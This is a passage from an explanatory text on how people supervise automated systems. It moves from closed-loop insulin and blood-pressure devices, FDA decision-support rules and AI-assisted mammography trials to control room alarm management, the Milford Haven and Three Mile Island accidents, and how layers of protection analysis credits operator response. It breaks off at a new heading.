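Five minutes later the reading is still 180, because the insulin has barely begun to work. A naive controller would give another 1.4 units, and by the end of an hour it would have given twelve such doses, or 16.8 units, which could kill the patient. A safe controller subtracts the insulin already in the body that has yet to act. The FDA wants manufacturers to consider limits on this quantity, on the dose, and on how fast the dose can change. Such limits matter because software can fail in ways its users cannot see, as it did when the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

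Patients also respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change with illness or the time of day. The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for these controllers, or an equivalent method. Under the standard, a manufacturer specifies how the whole system responds to a change, including how long glucose takes to settle at a new target, how far it overshoots, and how far from the target it stays afterwards. The manufacturer then has to check that the device meets those figures when, for example, the sensor is noisy or the patient takes another drug.

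When the device detects a fault it cannot resolve, it enters what the standard calls a fallback mode. For instance, if the sensor comes loose, an insulin pump might stop calculating doses and deliver insulin at a preset background rate. In the terms used for the reactor, the pump has gone from closed loop to open loop. The patient or nurse must then take over, and needs to know why the mode changed, how much drug the device has already given and how to fix the problem. When the automatic mode resumes, the device should ask for any doses the person gave by hand, so that it can include them in its calculation.

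A fallback mode depends on the user responding correctly. The FDA wants manufacturers to consider how long users take to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need, and to verify that users can perform the expected tasks. This treats the human response as part of the design that needs testing, whereas aviation regulators have sometimes assumed that people would respond as expected.

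A closed-loop device can prevent an alarm from sounding while a patient gets worse. When a patient bleeds internally after surgery, her blood pressure normally falls and sets off an alarm. But if a device is controlling her blood pressure, it keeps increasing the drug, so the pressure stays normal and no alarm sounds. The sign of trouble is the rising dose, which nobody may be watching. The FDA describes this hazard and recommends that devices display how much they are delivering, now and over time, and warn the user when they are close to their limits. However, the patient may have lost a lot of blood by the time the pump reaches its maximum rate, so the nurse does better to watch the trend in the dose than to wait for the warning.

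### Software that only gives advice

Software that recommends a treatment and leaves the decision to a doctor can escape FDA regulation altogether. In December 2016, Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list four conditions:

1. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
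2. It must work with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of them is a device. The FDA may then want evidence that the software is safe and effective, but doctors can still use it if it passes the FDA's review.

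The fourth condition concerns supervision, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how it applies. One example is a program that suggests a list of treatments for kidney failure. It names the practice guideline it uses, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and reports any missing test result. A doctor could reach the same list herself with the guideline and enough time.

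The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything and people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from routine facts such as weight and smoking can therefore go unregulated, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours counts as a medical device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical.

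The test works well for software that follows a guideline and badly for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The FDA gives an example of software that suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails the fourth condition, for these reasons:

- The doctor cannot tell which facts from the patient's record it used.
- She cannot judge whether the results would hold for her patients, because she has no details of how the cases were distributed by, for example, clinic or breast density.
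- She cannot see which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

A manufacturer could supply all of that and a doctor might still be unable to review the recommendation the way she could review the kidney program's. Information about the training cases and validation studies helps her judge how often the model is right about patients like hers, but not whether it is right about this one. A list of influential variables helps more, but knowing that age and breast density counted heavily doesn't let her redo a calculation that combined thousands of numbers. "The basis for the recommendation" can mean the evidence that a model generally works or the reasons for a particular answer, and when the model is opaque, a manufacturer can provide much more of the first than the second.

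One reply is that the test is still right to send opaque software to a regulator, who can study its performance on thousands of patients even when no doctor can check its reasoning at the bedside. This is persuasive when the software clearly fails the test. It is less persuasive for models that come with thorough documentation and a plausible explanation. These might pass even if doctors can't check their reasoning, because the condition concerns what the software is intended to let users do, and the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can do it.

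It is also unclear how much a doctor's review adds. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews trials of AI in diagnosis and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial on written cases, but the doctors had good advice available and made little use of it. A review process can therefore lose correct recommendations as well as catch wrong ones.

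### A diagnosis without a doctor reading the image

Some devices give results that no clinician has to check. Diabetes can damage the retina, and specialists traditionally look for the damage in photographs. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines the photographs itself and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in twelve months. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and no specialist has to read them.

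Sánchez reports the main trial of such a system, in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). If 1,000 people took the test and 100 of them had the disease, the system would find 87 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people who did not have the disease. A specialist would examine those 84 and correct the mistake, but nobody would check the 13 again until their next test.

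In decision support, the clinician's judgment is supposed to protect each patient, whereas here the protection comes from the trial and from limits set in advance, such as restricting the device to one disease and to adults not already diagnosed with it. In the terms used for the reactor, this is control through planning, with little monitoring while the device is in use. The argument for accepting the missed cases is that many people with diabetes never have the eye examination, and a clinic that can test them on the spot will find disease that no specialist would have seen. That argument is weaker where patients already see a specialist every year.

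### Who reads a mammogram?

Between these extremes, a hospital can keep the human reader and change how much she reads. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a further discussion may settle disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

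A Swedish trial known as MASAI redesigned this system. Software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which explains why the reading workload fell by 44%.

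Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

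| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse, and they decided beforehand to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

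The better sensitivity comes mostly from cancers found at screening. Sánchez gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced years later or never caused harm. The researchers did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. It is mildly reassuring that Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern.

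None of this shows how well a radiologist catches the software's mistakes. Suppose the software gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer. The cancer counts as found at screening if the single reader spots it, and may turn up later as an interval cancer if she doesn't. The headline figures mix these cases with all the others, so we can't tell from them whether the software did well because readers corrected it or because it was seldom wrong and they mostly agreed with it. A hospital would need to know which before reducing the number of readers any further.

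*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which an AI or a human gave the first opinion and a human gave the second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers seem to have been more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose. Cancer was also far more common in these images than in ordinary screening, and readers who expect to find cancer may well check more carefully.

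The Swedish results also don't carry over to other ways of sharing the work between AI and radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with two other prospective trials, one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and one in which it assisted a single reader. The review calculates an average effect but advises against using it, because the trials studied different questions.

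### Trusting a trainee and trusting a device

A supervisor who lets a resident work alone can base that decision on months of working with him. She can ask why he chose a drug and what else he considered, and his answer will help her tell whether he understood the case or made a lucky guess. If she corrects him, he should do better next time. He can also recognize when a case is beyond his ability and call her, which makes indirect supervision possible.

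Most medical devices offer little of this. Screening software does not learn from a radiologist who overrules it. It improves only when the manufacturer issues a new version, which then needs evidence of its own. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software used in MASAI. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader. Chatbots can at least answer questions about their advice, although an answer may sound convincing without describing how the model arrived at the advice.

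Devices have advantages too. Software doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift. Researchers can test it on more patients than a resident will see in training, and can compare it with standard practice in a randomised trial of 100,000 women, which no hospital has done with a resident's judgment. For a narrow, repetitive task, that kind of evidence may justify more trust in a device than a supervisor's opinion justifies in a trainee.

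But it has to keep holding after the device goes into use. A colleague can often spot a resident's lapse in a single case, whereas a model can become less reliable across a whole group of patients without making any error that looks strange at the bedside. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model ranked the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Routine use had not revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the model's predictions with what later happened to a large number of patients.

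## What does a control room ask of its operators?

Unlike a radiologist reading mammograms, who judges one woman's images at a time, the operator of a refinery unit is responsible for hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flows that affect one another. She can't watch them all, so she relies on automatic controllers to hold most of them steady and on alarms to alert her when something needs her attention. The engineers who design control rooms therefore have to decide when it is worth interrupting her.

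### From the pipe to the screen

A refinery or power station has instruments all over its pipes and vessels, and runs many feedback loops like the one described for the reactor. In most large plants, the controllers in these loops belong to a distributed control system, a network of computers that divides the work so that one failure does not stop the whole site.

Above the controllers is a supervisory layer, which adjusts their setpoints. The supervisor in this layer is a computer, which the operator supervises in turn. In *Future of Supervisory Systems in Process Industries*, the control engineer Nimmo traces the layer to the early 1970s, when plant computers could do little more than change the setpoints of separate electronic controllers. Even that helped during the start-up of one polymer process, where operators had adjusted the setpoints by hand as the polymer changed, and had often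 overcorrected and disturbed the process further. Today the distributed control system can run the plant without the supervisory computer, which stores past data, looks for better settings and handles some advanced control.

The operator monitors the plant from a console with several screens, which show diagrams with live readings, graphs of recent changes and a list of current alarms. She also uses the console to change setpoints and take manual control of valves.

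A separate safety system monitors for dangerous conditions. It usually has its own sensors, computer and shut-off valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable it too. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, the system can stop the feed without waiting for the operator. It can also send her alarms. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) covers alarms from both the safety system and the ordinary controls, since the operator has to deal with them all at one console.

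*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns that when operators run a plant from one room, communication often suffers and they can lose the hands-on overview they once had.

### Normal running, upsets and shutdowns

On a quiet shift, the console operator compares readings with the trends she expects, adjusts setpoints when the feed or the product changes, and talks by radio to colleagues out in the plant, who check pumps, take samples and prepare equipment for repair. At the end of the shift, she tells her replacement what is out of service and what looks odd.

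In an upset, the process moves away from its normal state and the automatic controllers can't bring it back. The operator has to find the cause, such as a failed pump or a change in the feed, decide whether she can steady the unit, and perhaps switch several valves to manual control at once. Nimmo points out that controllers can mask a fault early on by compensating for it, and that the consequences may then appear quickly. A closed-loop drug pump can hide a patient's bleeding in the same way.

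If the operator can't steady the unit, she has to shut it down, unless the safety system does so first. That means stopping the feed, removing heat and releasing pressure in a safe order. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so its operators must keep cooling it. Shutdowns are also very expensive, which gives people a reason to keep an unstable unit running.

Operators dealing with a plant upset have so little attention to spare that they may ignore extra help. Formentor, a European research programme, built an "intelligent watchdog" to assess risks and help diagnose faults, and tried it at a BP site in Scotland and a Total site in France. The system had its own screen, apart from the main console, and Nimmo says that operators facing a disturbance will not leave their only real means of control to consult another display. Both companies abandoned the system.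 Nimmo also blames the cost of the specialists who had to update its models whenever the plant changed, so we can't tell how much the separate screen contributed to the failure.

### What counts as an alarm?

Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* quotes the definition of an alarm in ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. An alarm is a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to an "equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response".

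The consultancy exida's guide *Alarm Management Services, Alarm Rationalization, ANSI/ISA-18.2-2009, EEMUA 191* explains what each part of the definition excludes. A message for a maintenance technician isn't an alarm, because it is not for the operator. A limit that only records data or triggers an automatic action isn't an alarm either, and neither is a notice that a pump has stopped, if that is a normal event. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) agrees about the pump and advises plants to present only alarms that are linked to a corrective action.

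An alarm that needs no response still takes the operator's attention. If an alarm sounds whenever a storage tank is half full, she must look at it, silence it and decide to ignore it, even though nobody has to do anything about it. After a hundred of these, she has good reason to expect that the next one won't matter either. When the plant is in trouble, the same alarm takes up a line on the alarm list while she is looking for something urgent. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) warns that operators who get too many alarms during stable operation stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them.

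The tank level may still be worth knowing, and it can go on a display or in a log. *Alarm Systems* (2024), the latest edition of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide EEMUA 191, treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. Designers can use these categories to pass on information without requiring the operator to act immediately.

HSE is slightly less strict, because it accepts alarms for conditions that need "timely assessment or action". Going to look at a pump would therefore count as a response. That is reasonable if what the operator finds could change what she does next, but it also lets engineers justify keeping almost any alarm by saying she ought to know about the condition. HSE mostly prevents this by asking that every alarm have a defined response and that the operator have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

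Plants acquire too many alarms because adding one looks like the safe choice whenever someone identifies another possible failure. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how the number grows until the volume of alarms in bad conditions itself causes failures.

### Justifying, ranking and counting alarms

Three related documents deal with which alarms a plant should have. EEMUA 191 appeared in 1999 and ISA-18.2 in 2009, and IEC adapted the first edition of IEC 62682 from ISA-18.2 in 2014. EEMUA 191 is guidance, while IEC 62682 also contains mandatory requirements. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition of EEMUA 191 aligned its terms with the standards and added material on remote sites.

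In the central step, called rationalisation, a team from operations, process control, maintenance and safety reviews the alarms one at a time. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, the team asks whether the alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether it requires an operator action, and whether other alarms already indicate the same thing. ISA says the team then determines, for each alarm that passes, its setpoint, the consequence of missing it, the operator's action, its priority and its class. When a safety study counts an alarm and the operator's response as one of the plant's safeguards, the IChemE Safety Centre wants the reasoning in writing.

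An alarm's setpoint is the reading that triggers it. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous at 100 °C, its temperature can rise by 1 °C a minute, and the operator needs 12 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and cool the batch (invented numbers again). The alarm must then sound by 88 °C. Setting it at 81 °C would give her more time, but ordinary fluctuations around 80 °C would often set it off. Even at 88 °C, a reading that hovers between 87.9 and 88.1 °C would trigger the alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A common fix is a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the temperature has fallen to, say, 86 °C.

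Operators use priority to decide which alarm to deal with first. A technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2022) describes the most common method as a grid that combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to respond. A leak that could injure someone within five minutes would rank above an equally dangerous one that takes an hour to develop. The usual target is for about 80% of the alarms that sound to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If the high-priority share is much larger, the IChemE Safety Centre concludes that either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly.

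The centre also gives benchmarks for a single operator's console, taken mostly from the three documents:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as a day | Under 5 (EEMUA: under 10) | More than 20 |

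The average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about that long to evaluate a problem, act on it and see the process recover. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. By the usual rule, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

That rule is lenient. If each alarm takes ten minutes to handle, an operator who receives nine in that time is already far behind, even though nine alarms don't count as a flood. Several alarms may share one cause, however, and a single action may clear them all. The 1% target is also less demanding than it sounds, because 1% of a month is about seven hours, and those hours will probably come when the plant is in trouble. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that operators don't really need alarms while the plant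 is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets. A good average on quiet days is therefore weak evidence that the alarms will work during an upset. The centre adds that the benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms, and that other plants may need to adjust them.

When a plant has too many alarms, engineers usually start by fixing the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly, since fixing a few of these can remove much of the load. If the alarm priorities are badly skewed, the centre recommends a full review, because changing them one alarm at a time can do harm. Engineers can estimate the effect of a change by counting how many of the past month's alarms would still have sounded.

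Rationalisation does less to reduce the burst of alarms when a large machine stops and all the readings downstream of it fall. NIH describes software that changes alarm settings to match the state of the equipment, so that a pump that is meant to be off doesn't trigger a low-flow alarm. Other software temporarily suppresses the alarms that engineers expect during such a burst. But an expected alarm can have an unexpected cause, in which case the software hides a signal the operator needs.

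### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, staff shut down that unit and, over the morning, all the other process units except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

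The storm had also upset the cracker. The outlet valve on one of its vessels, the debutaniser, was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full, and the liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off excess gas.

A drum on the way to the flare was meant to catch any liquid. According to *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020), an engineer's one-page summary, the drum's pumps had once emptied it quickly into storage tanks, but years before the accident the refinery had changed them to recycle the liquid slowly, to save product. The pumps could not empty the drum fast enough, so liquid entered an outlet pipe that was built for gas and weakened by corrosion, and the pipe broke.

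About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, ignited some 110 metres away and exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The explosion injured 26 people but killed nobody, largely because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took nine more to return to full capacity.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. That rate, 250 every ten minutes, is 25 times the threshold now used to define an alarm flood. If they had split the alarms equally and done nothing else, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. Meanwhile, staff were trying to restart one of the cracker's compressors.

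HSE blamed a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. The number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the displays did not give them the overview of the process they needed. An overview could have exposed the false valve reading, because a vessel must be filling if liquid keeps flowing in and none comes out. Marsh recommends that displays include this kind of balance for materials and heat.

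HSE also found that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and linked this to emergency procedures and training. During a flood of alarms, an operator will find it much easier to shut down if she already knows from her training and procedures when to do it.

Better alarms might not have prevented the explosion, since the faulty valve, slow pumps and corroded pipe would still have been there. But the operators had five hours, and with fewer alarms and a display that compared the flows, they would have had a good chance of finding the blockage or deciding to stop the unit.

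### Three Mile Island, 1979

Fifteen years earlier, a false valve indication had contributed to the best-known nuclear accident in the United States. On 28 March 1979, the pumps at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped supplying the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. Pressure in that circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), control room instruments indicated that it was closed.

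The indicator light showed whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it, not whether the valve was open. When the light went out, the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

The operators also misjudged how much water was in the reactor core. No instrument showed this, as *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that regulates its pressure. A high level there usually means that the rest of the system is full. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, some of the water in the reactor turned to steam and pushed water up into the tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

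The operators therefore believed that too much water was going in, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting water. The operators reduced the flow because they would have lost their normal control over the pressure if the pressuriser had filled completely. This would have made sense if the system really had been full. In fact, more than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, the core overheated and part of the fuel melted. The valve leaked for over two hours before the operators closed a backup valve. Marsh's *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (2023) records no injuries and a cost of $973 million.

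The operators had other clues. A timeline in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, describes how they dismissed correct readings as instrument failures. About 38 minutes in, they switched off pumps that had been removing water from the reactor building for nearly half an hour, without asking where the water was coming from. A minute later, instruments began to show rising neutron levels, a sign that the water was running low, but the operators did not know what this meant. The operator in the earlier reactor example caught a stuck thermometer because another instrument contradicted it. The Three Mile Island crew also had conflicting instruments, but trusted the wrong ones.

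Operator error is only part of the explanation for the Three Mile Island accident. In April 1979 an NRC bulletin identified six possible human, design and mechanical failures, including a misleading pressuriser level reading and closed valves that blocked both lines of the backup water supply when the accident began. Alarms rang throughout the accident, but removing the useless ones would not have been enough, because operators also needed a measurement that no installed instrument provided.

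Afterwards, the NRC required plants to show operators directly whether the relief valves were open, and to install instruments that would warn them when the core was short of cooling. Plants also had to put the most important safety readings on one display and review their control rooms for layouts and labels that could mislead people. The NRC has since written a detailed guide to designing displays and controls, which HSE considers useful in every industry.

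The emergency procedures changed as well. Before the accident, an operator had to identify the event, such as a loss of coolant, and then follow the procedure for it. The Three Mile Island crew did not recognise the leak in time, so a procedure for leaks did not help them. The newer procedures start from symptoms. If the water around the core is too close to boiling, the operators add more, whether or not they know where it is going. They can do this only if the instruments show how close to boiling the water is, so the new procedures depended on the new instruments.

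## When can a person be counted on to intervene?

The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to close off a leaking valve, and those at Milford Haven had five hours to shut down a unit. Neither crew acted in time. An engineer designing a plant has to decide in advance how far to rely on operators to respond. In the process industries, engineers usually express the answer as the probability that the operator will fail.

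### Multiplying the safeguards

That number goes into a calculation called layers of protection analysis, or LOPA. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces it to the 1990s, when the American Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed it. British fuel depots took it up after December 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed and the vapour exploded. Drawing on the description that King (2015), in *LOPA*, gives, a team works as follows:

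1. It describes the accident it wants to prevent.
2. It lists the initiating events, meaning the faults or mistakes that could start the accident, and estimates how often each occurs.
3. It lists the protection layers, each of which could stop the accident by itself, and gives each a probability of failure on demand.
4. It lists any other conditions the accident needs, such as a spark, with their probabilities.
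5. It multiplies these figures for each initiating event, adds up the results and compares the total with a target.

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once in 10 years (all these figures are invented). An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10. Behind her is an automatic shutdown system with its own thermometer, which fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of accidents is then:

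0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one accident in 10,000 years for a single reactor, or about one a century for a company with 100 such reactors. If the company's target is one accident per reactor in 10,000 years, the design just meets it.

Now suppose the initiating event is a stuck thermometer, also once in 10 years. The alarm uses the same thermometer, so it never sounds. The operator is as competent as before, but she has nothing to respond to, so her probability of failure becomes 1:

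0.1 per year × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

The result is one accident in 1,000 years, ten times the target rate. The company could fit the alarm with its own thermometer or buy a better shutdown system, but more operator training would make no difference.

Chambers works through the same problem for a petrol tank. Chambers gives the control room operator a failure probability of 0.1 when the initiating event is somebody's mistake, and 1 when it is a faulty level gauge, because that gauge also drives the alarm. Chambers also counts people as causes. If staff connect a ship to the wrong tank once in 200 attempts and fill tanks 50 times a year, they will make that mistake once every four years on average. Chambers's main point is that teams often consider one initiating event at a time. In the example, the worst single event calls for an additional shutdown system that fails no more than about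 1 time in 60, while all five events together call for one that fails no more than 1 time in 219.

### What a human response has to pass

A safeguard counts in a risk calculation only if it meets certain criteria. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Alarm Management* (2024) lists the properties of an independent protection layer as specific, independent, dependable, effective and open to checking. Bridges (2010), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, applies similar tests to people and adds that they must act fast enough and stay in practice.

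King describes a real alarm that failed several of these tests. It warned of a high temperature in fuel gas, and the analysis gave the operator's response a failure probability of 0.1. The plant's manual told the operator to check a steam valve, confirm that a bypass was closed and check the gas flow. None of those steps would stop the temperature rising, so the response was not specific to the danger. The manual also described the consequences of ignoring the alarm as minor and commercial, although the team had judged that up to 16 people could die. The operator also had only a few minutes to respond. King concludes that a failure probability of 1 would have been more reasonable.

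Independence is harder to achieve with people than with equipment. If two alarms reach the same person in the same control room, King thinks counting only one of them is more defensible. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 would assume that an operator who misses the first alarm is no more likely than usual to miss the second, but if she is out of the room she will miss both. Bridges extends this to colleagues. When one member of a work group makes the initiating mistake, neither the others nor their supervisor normally count as protection against it, because people who trust each other stop checking.

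Practice is the test that takes the most time. Bridges wants everyone who might have to respond to an alarm to demonstrate the response in a timed test at least once a year, and wants the plant to keep the results for auditors. At one plant with 130 such responses, spending ten minutes on each would take every operator about 22 hours a year, or roughly 1% of working time. Bridges assumes a 100% chance of failure for any response that nobody practises.

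### One time in ten

HSE puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system at 1 in 10. Where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps them under review, HSE accepts that a figure "not better than" 1 in 100 may be achievable.

Those figures cover only the person. The alarm and the equipment the operator uses to respond are part of the same protection layer, and they can fail too. If, for illustration, the sensor fails 2% of the time, the operator 10% and the valve 3%, the whole layer works 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 86% of the time. It therefore fails about 1 time in 7, so a team that assumed a failure probability of 0.1 would have overestimated the layer's reliability.

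HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says that if a plant relies on an alarm to help prevent a major accident, that alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than the others. It calls these "highly managed alarms", a term from the alarm standard IEC 62682, and divides them into two classes. An alarm in the lower class reduces the risk by a factor of up to 10. An alarm meant to reduce it further counts as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown, and the relevant good practice is IEC 61511, the standard for such systems. For such alarms, HSE's technical guidance repeats EEMUA's advice that they should normally be separate from the ordinary control system and stay in view for as long as they are active. The operator's written response should be "simple, obvious and invariant".

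Some companies give people no credit. Bridges says one reason is that human error is troublesome both to estimate and to measure at a particular site. A company that enters 1 as the operator's probability of failure will need more automatic protection to reach its target, and it may pay for equipment that a good crew makes unnecessary, but its safety case won't depend on a number it can't check. Dow took a middle course, using a tool described in Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* to decide, within about 15 minutes, whether a particular response deserves a figure of 0.1. The tool can suggest that a better figure might be possible, but it can't establish one.

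### Where the figures come from

Much of the trouble with these figures comes from how people choose them. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what British regulators found when, after Buncefield, they reviewed the analyses that fuel depots had submitted. Some sites claimed that their operators would fail only 1 time in 1,000, because this was the middle of a range printed in a standard. HSE's specialists considered this a very low rate that would need strong evidence. One engineer did not know where the company's figures had come from, only that it had always used them. None of the analyses listed a human factors specialist on its team.

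Several sites had used HEART, a method that starts with a basic error rate for a type of task and raises it for conditions that make errors more likely. They used the basic rate without adjusting it for those conditions, which made their operators seem more reliable than the full method would have.

Plants can collect their own evidence of how reliably operators respond to alarms. Bridges reports tests at two chemical plants, one in Texas and one in Malaysia, where a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card naming an alarm and timed the response. No operator failed in 78 tests covering eight alarms. Six of the alarms had ten tests each, and an operator who really fails 1 time in 10 would get through ten tests about a third of the time, so ten passes for one alarm are weak evidence. All 78 together are much better evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, provided that the alarms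 are similar. Because operators were handed a card, the tests could not show how often they would fail to notice a real alarm. Some of the staff involved suggested adding stress and surprise to make the tests more realistic.

A deeper problem is that a person's reliability changes. Chambers and Pearson report that it can vary significantly from hour to hour and from one operator to another, for reasons that include fatigue, illness, experience and the time of day. A long-term average may be a poor guide to any particular shift. Suppose an operator fails 5% of the time on nine shifts and 55% of the time on the tenth, when she is exhausted. Her 10% average is right for the calculation only if faults are no more likely on the tenth shift than on the others.

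Faults are often more likely at the times when operators are also more likely to make mistakes. Bridges estimates that roughly 65% of accidents in chemical plants and similar facilities happen during start-up, and warns that weeks of overtime before a restart can raise error rates by a factor of 10 or 20. A rushed restart makes both faults and operator errors more likely, so multiplying the frequency of faults by the operator's average failure rate wrongly treats the two as unrelated.

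Experts also disagree on the basic failure rates. In a 1982 analysis described in *Item B-17*, the US nuclear regulator, NRC, assumed that trained operators fail 1 time in 100 in the stressful early part of an emergency and 1 time in 1,000 later. The rate NRC assumed for people under high stress, 1 in 100, is the lowest that HSE accepts for anyone. NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties and said that a more specific analysis could change its comparison of costs and benefits by a factor of 10 to 100.

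The defence of the 1 in 10 figure is that it was only meant as a rough estimate. LOPA works in powers of ten, and Chambers and Pearson find the usual screening values reasonable for most purposes if the plant is well managed. This defence is fair when 0.1 is the lowest failure probability a company may claim for a response that has passed the other tests. It is weak when used to support 0.001, or a 0.1 that a team copied from a table without asking what the operator was supposed to do.

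### Minutes as a budget

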